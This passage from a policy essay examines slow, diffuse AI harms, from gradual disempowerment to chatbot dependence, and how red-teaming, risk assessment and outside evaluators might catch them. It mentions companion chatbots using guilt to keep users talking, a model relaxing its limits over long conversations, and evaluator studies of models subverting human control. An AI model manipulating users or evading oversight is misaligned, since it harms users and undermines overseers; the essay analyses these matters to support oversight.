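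Education departments are in a stronger position, since they already test pupils, and several American states also pay for the AI tutors. K-12 Dive reports that Indiana supported tutoring in 112 schools and found that usage was lower than the schools had requested. Usage figures are easy to collect, but to find out how the tutors affect learning, a state would have to compare test results in schools that use them with results in similar schools that don't.

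| Harm | Duty | Data | Budget | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of unaided medical skill | Weak | Partly, in registries that mix doctor and software | Partly | Partly, unused |
| Weaker learning in public schools | Yes | Partly, better on usage than on effects | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional dependence without a crisis | Weak | Mostly held by companies | Partly | Partly |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Partly | Yes on jobs, little on the cause | Partly | Weak |
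| Weaker personal judgement | No | One company's research | No | No |

Even the "yes" entries concern learning or jobs in general. Nobody is required to find out how much of a change is due to AI. Without knowing this, an institution may apply the wrong remedy, such as retraining programmers for junior jobs that no longer exist.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

So far these harms look serious at most, and a long way from threatening civilisation. There are two arguments that slow changes could still end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

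Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative scenario, many AI systems cause local disruptions, such as job losses, false news and security breaches. These spread through connected parts of the economy, politics and the military, and make one another worse. Society gradually becomes less able to correct itself, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

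Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, surveillance and unemployment. A cyberattack cuts power on three continents, and markets crash. People no longer trust any source of news, so they cannot agree on what is happening, and riots and then wars follow.

The first two steps need little defence, since AI already causes local harm and modern economies are closely connected. The claim that recovery becomes impossible is much harder to support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic did show how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years. In the scenario, slow harm makes society fragile, but it also takes a huge cyberattack to cause the collapse.

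Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, with no organised opposition or serious conflict over AI. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries along a downward path, but it identifies the main gap, which is that Kasirzadeh doesn't explain why the recoveries should keep falling short. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet tell whether society is approaching one. In response to the charge of unpredictability, Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring many sectors at once and looking for compounding effects.

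### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer an argument that requires neither a triggering disaster nor an AI system that seeks power. It has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
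3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Failures spread between systems, as when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

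Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60% of American national income for over a century, which is good evidence that the economy currently needs people. It is less clear that institutions serve people because they need them. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, points to states that rely on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens, including Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. But its claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power. Norway was a healthy democracy before it found oil and remains one. These cases suggest that people can stay prosperous when a state doesn't need their labour, and that their political influence may depend on whether strong institutions already exist.

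That resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The third step has drawn the most detailed reply. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, accepts that wages could disappear but argues that humans would still own the capital and could tax whatever AI systems earned. On this view, power would likely become extremely concentrated among a few owners and officials, and most people, but not everyone, would lose influence. Those few could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it. The notes estimate that total disempowerment in a world where AI systems reliably do what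 people want is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is much less comforting to anyone outside the small group of owners. Shares and tax revenue also benefit ordinary people only while a state enforces their claims, and whether states would keep doing so is part of the dispute. Kulveit and colleagues add that competition discourages restraint, since a company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't.

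Jedlička's objection also applies here, because people may organise against AI long before they become powerless. Georgia's voters replaced two utility commissioners over electricity bills, and the six steps leave out this kind of corrective reaction. But those voters could see their bills, and people seem much less likely to resist a loss of skill or judgement that they cannot see. They may also accept relative disempowerment if it comes with rising incomes.

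*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests leaving much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and powerful AI could help. Like Karnofsky's similar argument about economic harm, this depends on somebody watching for the problem. It also depends on the loss being reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence that there will never be a realistic way to restore. The studies of doctors, students and young workers provide only indirect evidence about loss of influence, and none about whether it would be permanent. Of these studies, only the Norwegian trial took the AI away to check for recovery.

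No institution owns either of these risks as a whole. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent and no defining event. It concludes that much of the work of managing the risk would fall downstream, to whoever oversees AI's integration into society and looks after people's economic needs. In practice that means labour ministries, schools, medical boards and courts. Each could see a small change in its own field and reasonably decide it was not an emergency.

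## Widening what red-teaming looks for

Labour ministries and medical boards can notice slow harms only after people start using a product. Testing before release could catch some of these harms earlier, but only if testers look for them.

### What developers report testing

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) compares 186 reports developers published when releasing a model with 248 later sources, most from outside the company. It covers seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, uneven performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation.

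Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. This gap overstates the difference in effort, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for these subjects, and a study devoted to bias will naturally describe its bias test in detail. The scores also measure how much an evaluator reported, not how good the test was, and companies may run tests they never publish.

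Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Outsiders hardly covered them either, because they depend on the developer to disclose whom it hired. Scores for environmental reporting averaged 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025, so developers know how to report environmental impact but mostly stopped. One developer interviewed for the study said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies "just don't report anything".

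The study left out effects on people and society, such as inequality and lost jobs, because these depend on how people use a model. It therefore can't show how often anyone tests for the radiologists' loss of skill, but it found little reporting on harms that are much easier to measure.

System cards, the long reports that companies publish with new models, still had these gaps in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, political bias, and the model's own welfare. Its table of contents has no heading for environmental impact, and its paragraph on crowd workers describes Anthropic's standards but not the workers' pay or numbers.

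Companies have made more progress on long conversations. Anthropic's experts write a persona, goals and tactics for an imaginary user, and another Claude model plays the part. In tests on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.3% of single messages but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations. Those tests left out the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app. With them, the figure for longer conversations rose to 94%. The size of the gap between single messages and longer conversations is uncertain, because the two tests use different measures and the 60% has a margin of error of 14 points. But reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes "relaxed a line it had already drawn" as a conversation went on.

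OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar tests, in which usually no single message reveals that a user may intend harm. It also lists emotional reliance as one of six categories of tests for users under 18.

### Harms made of acceptable replies

Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion chatbot every evening for three months. The chatbot is kind, never says anything dangerous, and suggests calling a friend in 5% of conversations. Another version does so in 20%. Over 90 evenings, he would get four or five suggestions from the first version and 18 from the second. No conversation breaks a rule, because a chatbot needn't mention friends every evening. A tester who scores one reply at a time can't see the difference, because it is a difference in rate across many conversations.

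The usual format of red-teaming makes this harm even harder to find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed exercises in which crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Testers usually play an attacker, but the lonely man isn't trying to get anything forbidden, and few policies forbid a chatbot from being good company.

One exception is OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI added a test of whether a model's replies comply with the policy. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that compliance rose from 50% to 97% after an update. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly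 users. Neither the compliance score nor the estimate shows whether the update made anyone less dependent.

Red-teaming can already find some harms that result from a series of ordinary-looking steps. In Anthropic's new tests on influence operations, the simulated user gradually reveals a plan to deceive people while asking for help with tasks such as debugging code, classifying posts or editing text. The model can refuse once it detects the plan, but in the lonely man's case there is no plan to detect.

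### Testers from affected groups

Red-teamers can widen their search by systematically varying testers' instructions and recruiting people whom the harm would affect. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) did both. Each tester received a randomly generated combination of a rule for the model to break, a level of aggressiveness and a type of use, such as entertainment, and then chose a topic. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group by race, gender or both. The 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations. Two people judged each conversation and explained their reasons, and a third also judged it if they strongly disagreed. For hate speech and stereotypes, the judges normally belonged to the targeted group.

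Judges from the targeted group considered the hate speech rule broken in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other judges. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Testers who targeted their own group were no better than other testers at getting the model to break the rules. In this experiment, then, involving affected people mainly improved the judging of responses rather than the search for failures. Testing race and gender together also showed that the model stereotyped some groups of women of colour more than separate tests of race and gender would have predicted.

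STAR still starts from a company's list of rules. Weidinger and colleagues tested only in English and limited the instructions to five elements because people can't keep many more in mind.

The most useful result for slow harms may be a comparison of red-teaming with real complaints. Weidinger and colleagues used software to group conversations by topic, both in three red-teaming collections and among conversations that ordinary users had flagged as undesirable. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but no more than 1.3% of any red-teaming collection. The software may have grouped some conversations by style, but a gap that large suggests that red-teamers neglect one of the main things people use chatbots for. The shopping assistant's bias would also appear in conversations of this kind.

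### Public exercises

Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, helped run the best-known one at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. More than 2,000 volunteers took part. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that organisers removed enough technical barriers for novices and even children to join. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's media regulator had people from nine Asian countries look for cultural bias in English and in regional languages. Few company testers could have done this.

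More red-teamers don't guarantee a wider search. In the STAR comparison, the most common DEF CON conversations were about passwords, personal data and how models were trained. Weidinger and colleagues cite this as evidence that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage. But the organisers had set specific challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number, which probably explain some of the clustering around these topics.

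Volunteers who red-team a model at a conference can't observe three months of use. Organisers could instead choose topics from what long-term users already report, such as the grief over discontinued AI companions that appeared in thousands of Reddit posts. But as Gillespie and colleagues point out, red-teamers would still depend on the companies' goodwill for access to the models and for any response to the findings.

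### Simulated users

A language model that plays the user can hold many long conversations cheaply. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations* (2025), Jiseung Hong and colleagues tested 17 models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They had a user keep pressing a point and recorded how many turns each model took to give in. A developer can compare that number between versions of a model, and a one-reply test would miss a model that gives in on the fifth turn.

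Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to count how often chatbots showed 14 humanlike behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming a personal relationship. Most of these behaviours first appeared only after several turns. The researchers then had 1,101 people talk to a chatbot and found that these behaviours predicted how humanlike people thought it was.

That check matters because a simulated user has no real friendships to lose. If its messages become more dependent by week ten, this may only reflect how the model generating them portrays lonely people. Simulated users provide good evidence of how a chatbot behaves over 90 evenings, but only studies of real people can show how those conversations affect them.

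### Simulated populations

Some harms become visible only when testers compare many users. Suppose testers send 1,000 simulated shoppers to the biased assistant and 1,000 to a version that knows nothing about commissions. A single shopper buying an expensive kettle wouldn't show bias, since the kettle might be better. But if the prices people pay for similar goods have a standard deviation of $100, chance would seldom produce an average gap of more than $9 between the groups, so a $20 gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. The testers would also need to check that the more expensive goods were no better.

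Simulations can also involve many AI systems. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had AI pricing agents compete in a simulated market. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Checking one agent's price on one day would not have revealed the problem.

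The results are only as realistic as the simulated people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) used two-hour interviews to build AI simulations of 1,052 people. The simulations matched participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive for opinions, but it doesn't show that simulations can predict who will stop seeing friends after three months of using a chatbot.

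### Testing a court or a journal

AI red-teaming took its name from war games, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recounts. War games can test a plan or an organisation as well as a piece of equipment, and AI red-teamers could likewise test a court or a journal.

In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through the government's website. The generated comments made up more than half of the total. Weiss then told officials which ones to disregard, and found that people did no better than guessing when they tried to tell the generated comments from human ones. The harm would have been to the consultation, even though each comment was acceptable on its own.

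A journal could run a safer version on a copy of its own queue. Suppose it receives 100 manuscripts a month and its reviewers can handle 110. If AI-assisted writing raises submissions by a third, the backlog grows by 23 a month and reaches 276 after a year, or two and a half months' work. The journal could vary the number and quality of generated manuscripts and measure how long good papers wait, how many bad ones get through, and when reviewers start to decline reviews. Similarly, a court could give clerks a mock caseload with some invented citations.

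Such exercises need the institution's consent. Researchers at the University of Minnesota secretly sent flawed changes to the maintainers of the Linux operating system to see whether they would notice. In 2021 the project banned contributions from the whole university. The maintainers had reason to be angry, because the experiment had imposed on them the kind of unpaid checking described earlier.

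### A scope statement for a companion chatbot

A scope statement sets out what a red team should test and how to judge the result. Feffer and colleagues list questions for planning one, such as how much risk is acceptable, what resources are available, who will see the report and who must fix the problems. The table applies some of these questions to a companion chatbot, and all its numbers are illustrative.

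| | Usual scope | Widened scope |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can testers make the chatbot produce forbidden content? | After three months, do users spend less time with other people? |
| Object | The model, in new conversations | The whole product, including memory and notifications |
| Participants | 50 people playing attackers | 300 simulated users, then 1,600 adult volunteers |
| Duration | 45 minutes each | 90 simulated evenings, then 12 weeks |
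| Main measure | Share of replies that break a policy | Share of volunteers whose time with friends and family falls by at least a quarter |
| Stopping rule | None | Launch waits if the chatbot group does worse by more than 3.5 percentage points |
| Recipients | The safety team | An executive who can delay the launch, an outside health panel, the volunteers and the public |

The simulated stage is for finding features worth testing on people. It measures how often the chatbot encourages contact with friends, agrees with unfair complaints about them, or presses a user to stay. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps and found that more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt to keep the user talking.

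In the second stage, the organisers give half the volunteers the chatbot and put the other half on a waiting list. Everyone keeps a diary of time spent with other people. If 10% of the waiting-list group and 15% of the chatbot group cut that time by a quarter, the formula from the colonoscopy example gives a sample size of about 680 people per group. Recruiting 800 per group allows for dropouts. With 680 in each group, a gap of more than about 3.5 percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance. Volunteers also report failed attempts to cut down on chatbot use and answer an open question about what has changed.

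The exercise also needs rules to protect volunteers. Anyone who shows signs of suicidal thinking leaves the trial and speaks to a clinician the same day. Independent monitors check the results after four and eight weeks and stop the trial if the gap between the groups exceeds 10 points.

By this stage the exercise is closer to a medical trial than to red-teaming, with similar drawbacks. The company may have replaced the underlying model before the twelve weeks are over. It could rerun the cheaper simulated stage on each new model and save the human trial for features that carry over between models, such as notifications. The trial also excludes children. Some people on the waiting list will use a competitor's chatbot, which would make the harm look smaller.

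### Security theatre and the strain on testers

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. Every exercise found problematic or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half of the published accounts gave specific examples of what testers found. Some testers with limited time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", which reassures people more than it protects them.

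A company may have fixed the faults found in red-teaming before releasing a product, so the release doesn't show that it ignored its testers. However, Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. They also found that in every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by members of Microsoft's red team, defends the practice in a similar way. It acknowledges the "healthy dose of skepticism" about such work and describes tests of whole products, including one of how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. But the paper is the team's account of its own work, and it is better evidence of what red teams can examine than of how often their findings change a product.

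Red-teaming is hardest to defend against the charge that it is theatre when no rule connects its findings to decisions. OpenAI's framework has such a rule for hacking ability but not for gradual dependence on AI.

Gillespie and colleagues raise a different objection, about harm to the testers. They compare red-teaming with content moderation, in which social media companies hired contractors to view disturbing posts and were slow to deal with the psychological damage. Red-teamers also have to invent the disturbing material. They may spend a day thinking like a sex trafficker or a racist, which can cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own values. There is little research on how common this is. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that some people at a red-teaming event may need a therapist even if nobody uses the one provided.

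Widening the search could make red-teaming more harmful to testers. STAR's method depends on people reading hate speech about their own group, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative. Weidinger and colleagues paid testers by time at local living-wage rates and let them take breaks and opt out, which is a reasonable minimum. Simulated users would spare some testers, but Gillespie and colleagues expect that people will still have to make difficult judgements, and that automation may hide these people and draw money away from their care.

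### Harms no red team can find

Testers can't find some harms by using a product. The illustrators lose income because thousands of clients change what they buy, and a data centre's water use has to be read from a meter. Radiologists lose skill over years of ordinary work with AI. A simulation of the news sites that lay off fact-checkers to keep up with one another would mostly reproduce its designer's assumptions.

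Unlike most diffuse harms, sameness in writing is quick to test for. In an afternoon, a tester could ask a model for 1,000 stories and measure how similar they are.

Even a wide scope statement directs attention to some harms and away from others. If three months with an agreeable companion made people less patient with friends who disagree with them, the volunteers might still see those friends just as often. Their diaries would show no change, and they might not think to mention their impatience in the open question.

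## Widening risk assessment and giving leftover harms an owner

A risk assessment can use evidence that no red team can produce, such as payroll records, water meter readings and yearly tests of doctors working without AI. Proposals to use such evidence already exist. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) draws on 13 frameworks to list 831 measures against AI risks. Its classification has headings for environmental impact, for effects on employment, politics and culture, and for monitoring after release. But four of the 13 frameworks don't link their measures to particular risks, so a company could adopt one of those measures without anyone knowing which harm it was supposed to reduce.

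Environmental law, drug regulation, product safety and banking have all had to deal with harms that can't be attributed to any single event or company. Their methods could be adapted to AI, though all have known weaknesses.

### Counting totals as well as events

Twenty sawmills may ruin a river even if each one alone would do it little harm. US rules from 1978 therefore required federal agencies to consider a project's "cumulative impact", meaning its effect added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carries them out. Canada and the EU have similar requirements.

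Suppose five companies each sell a shopping assistant to 20 million people, and each user overpays by $20 a year. Each company's users lose $400 million a year, which would fall below California's billion-dollar threshold even if the law did not require the losses to come from a single incident. Across all five companies, users lose $2 billion a year. A cumulative assessment would start from that total and then work out each company's share.

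This kind of assessment has often failed when a project's developer carries it out. *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (Duinker and Greig, 2006) argued that the practice might be doing more harm than good. A developer can truthfully report that one more project adds little to the existing damage, and the next developer treats the damaged landscape as the starting point.

British Columbia approved logging, drilling and roads in this piecemeal way on the lands of the Blueberry River First Nations. By 2018, about 85% of the area in dispute was within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance. In 2021 the province's Supreme Court ruled that the cumulative damage had breached a treaty protecting the community's way of life. A 2023 agreement limited how much land new oil and gas projects could disturb each year.

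For AI, this suggests that a public body should calculate the total harm and set any limit on it. Otherwise each maker of an image generator could report that it accounts for only a small part of the illustrators' lost income.

The main objection is that many AI harms can't be added up. We can total gallons of water or dollars, but nobody knows how to add up the similarities among a million stories, or how much similarity would be too much. The method is therefore best suited to water, electricity and money. A fair total would also have to include benefits, such as the time shoppers save.

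### Watching for signals after release

The drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children before its maker withdrew it in 1961. Britain responded in 1964 with the Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors, and now patients, report suspected side effects. One report proves little, because the patient might have become ill anyway, so regulators look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of a drug's reports.

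The same calculation could be applied to chatbots. Suppose a regulator has received 100,000 complaints, in these invented numbers:

| | Withdrawal from friends | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |
| All other chatbots | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

(60 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (980 ÷ 98,000) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

Under a common rule, a signal requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Here the chi-squared value is over 70, so the regulator should investigate Chatbot A. The regulator doesn't know how many people use each product or how many never complain, so it can't conclude from the ratio that Chatbot A's users are three times as likely to lose touch with friends.

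Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and S. Davis (2001) tried the method on 15 new drugs and found 481 signals. About 70% were already known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation.

The method can identify a product that is worse than its competitors, but it can't detect a harm that all of them cause equally, which is a serious weakness for AI. If withdrawal from friends made up 3% of complaints about every chatbot, the ratio would be 1 and there would be no signal.

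Reports of side effects have helped remove many dangerous drugs, though often slowly. Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson (2016) studied 462 medicines withdrawn because of side effects. Case reports were part of the evidence for 72% of them, but the median delay between the first report and the first withdrawal was six years. Most side effects are also never reported, with a review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) putting the median share at 94%.

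Reports are least useful when the harm is already common. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many patients were at an age when heart attacks are common, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug. David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Loneliness and lost skill are also common without AI, so complaints alone would be a poor way to detect AI's contribution.

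The FDA then built Sentinel, a system for searching insurance and medical records. Insurers and hospitals keep the records, run the FDA's queries themselves and send back summaries. AI companies could do the same without handing over anyone's conversations. To make this useful, they would have to share:

- how many people use each product, by age group and hours of use;
- when they changed the model, its memory or its notifications;
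- how many complaints they received about each type of harm;
- a way for outside researchers to invite a random sample of users to join a long study.

Companies disclose little of this now. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, scores AI developers on 100 items. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, although the index had added companies and questions. Developers were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. General statements earn little credit. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the index, gives OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data, although OpenAI had named the public internet, partners and users as sources.

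Privacy is the strongest objection, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a doctor. Sentinel's design reduces that danger, but companies would still have to classify sensitive conversations to count complaints about them. The data also wouldn't cover the radiologists, because hospitals, not AI companies, hold the records of their work.

### Reporting trends and flaws

Incident forms such as the OECD's common reporting framework are designed for events, like a fraud committed with a copied voice. A trend report would instead need to state whom the company measured, the rate at the start and end, the comparison group, and what changed in between. For example, a company might report that the share of adult users who spent over three hours a day on its chatbot rose from 1% to 1.6% in the six months after it added memory, but stayed at 1% among users without the feature.

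EU law already requires such reports from makers of medical devices. They must report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents or expected side effects if it could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. But each manufacturer specifies its own method for detecting an increase, and the EU database meant to hold the reports has run years late, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well the requirement works.

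People can report a flaw even earlier, before anyone has been hurt. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every company affected. A tester who found that the shopping assistant favoured sellers who paid commission could report it without first proving what shoppers had lost.

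The proposal borrows from software security, where a coordination centre has passed on reports of flaws since 1988. That system has helped companies fix many flaws, but it also produced the flood of worthless reports that led curl to end its rewards. Requiring people to verify each flaw before reporting it would help here too. Flaw reports also don't address harms from products that work as intended, such as the radiologists' software.

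### A body for what is left over

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the insurance group AIG sold protection on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. State regulators supervised its insurance companies, and a federal agency for savings banks supervised the parent company. None of them was responsible for what would happen to the rest of the financial system if AIG couldn't pay. When it couldn't, the US government committed $182 billion to rescue it.

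Governments then created bodies to look after the whole financial system. Britain's Financial Policy Committee, part of the Bank of England, comes closest to passing the four-part test. It has a legal duty to identify and reduce risks to the whole system, and it uses the Bank's data and staff. It can give regulators binding directions on some matters and recommendations on others, and regulators must follow the recommendations or publicly explain why they haven't. In 2014 it recommended that lenders limit loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of their new mortgages, and regulators put the limit into effect.

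The committee has also missed chances to act. In 2018 it examined pension funds' use of borrowing, but in 2022 that borrowing nearly caused the collapse of the British government bond market, and the Bank had to buy £19.3 billion of bonds. The American equivalent, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, placed four non-bank companies under stricter supervision. MetLife got the decision against it overturned in court in 2016, and by the end of 2018 none of the four was still under that supervision.

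A similar body for AI could keep a public register of harms that no institution owns. It would need the power to demand data, a budget for studies and the right to make comply-or-explain recommendations. For example, it could ask medical boards to have radiologists read some scans without AI every year, and a board that refused would have to publish its reasons. It could also ask a labour ministry to track freelance illustrators' incomes. Staff would reread the cases filed under "other" in incident databases. They would remove a harm from the register once it had an owner or the evidence no longer supported it.

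Such a body might achieve much less than its financial counterparts. Central bankers and financial regulators share a subject, whereas this body would have to deal with subjects as unrelated as doctors, wells and prose. It could easily end up advising institutions that know more than it does. A comply-or-explain rule would at least create a public record of who had refused to act, but a determined medical board could still refuse.

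### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies had to decide what independent assessors would examine. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations.

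Outside testers used to work mainly on finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already taken a broader approach, assessing the dangers of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

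The new agreements widen what assessors can see much more than the kinds of harm they look for.

| Assessor | Company | Published subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor its models |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice |
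| Transluce | OpenAI | How well internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |

OpenAI wrote that the first assessments "focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). None of the subjects in the OpenAI assessments covers jobs, water, professional skill or how months of use affect a person. Transluce's work comes closest, but it concerns whether tests can detect manipulation by a model, not how users change over time. METR's agreement with Anthropic is formally broader, but METR's first major report under it was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

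The terms also limit what the public will learn. METR's six researchers have company laptops and office space at Anthropic, according to a Ukrainian news report on the agreement (Syzov, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

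METR had those rights, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A UK parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions, and Anthropic declined to give it the missing information. The company's reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), accepts that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and says that the information could speed up other AI developers.

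OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether they get more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo's six people have four months, and they can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

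Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

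Redaction could be an even bigger problem if assessors studied emotional dependence. The most useful evidence would come from customers' conversations, and customer data is one of the categories Anthropic can remove. The terms might allow totals and averages, but the published examples of them don't make this clear.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is apt, but before 2008 examiners judged the safety of one bank at a time, so they missed dangers that arose between firms. Assessors inside separate AI companies could similarly approve five shopping assistants without anyone adding up the total loss.

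METR's researchers are well qualified to study models that evade control, but it would take clinicians to study the radiologists and labour economists to study the illustrators. Companies are also poor judges of which outside experts they need. Kenneth Bamberger (2006) argued that firms' routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators want them to find. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2009) concluded that companies setting standards for their own conduct lack independence and are weak on questions of values.

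Technical fixes can also work as intended without preventing the harm. After Hurricane Katrina, the United States spent $14.5 billion on flood defences for New Orleans, but weak public services had also contributed to the deaths. For a companion chatbot, a better filter on individual replies might prevent less harm than a doctor asking lonely patients how they spend their evenings. The hospital, school or employer that uses a product will often be better placed than its developer to notice such problems.

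Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that assessors should produce and publish evidence because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify. This applies even more to slow harms. For example, no company claims that its chatbot leaves users' friendships intact, so an assessor who only checked companies' claims would not examine that harm.

### The case against widening

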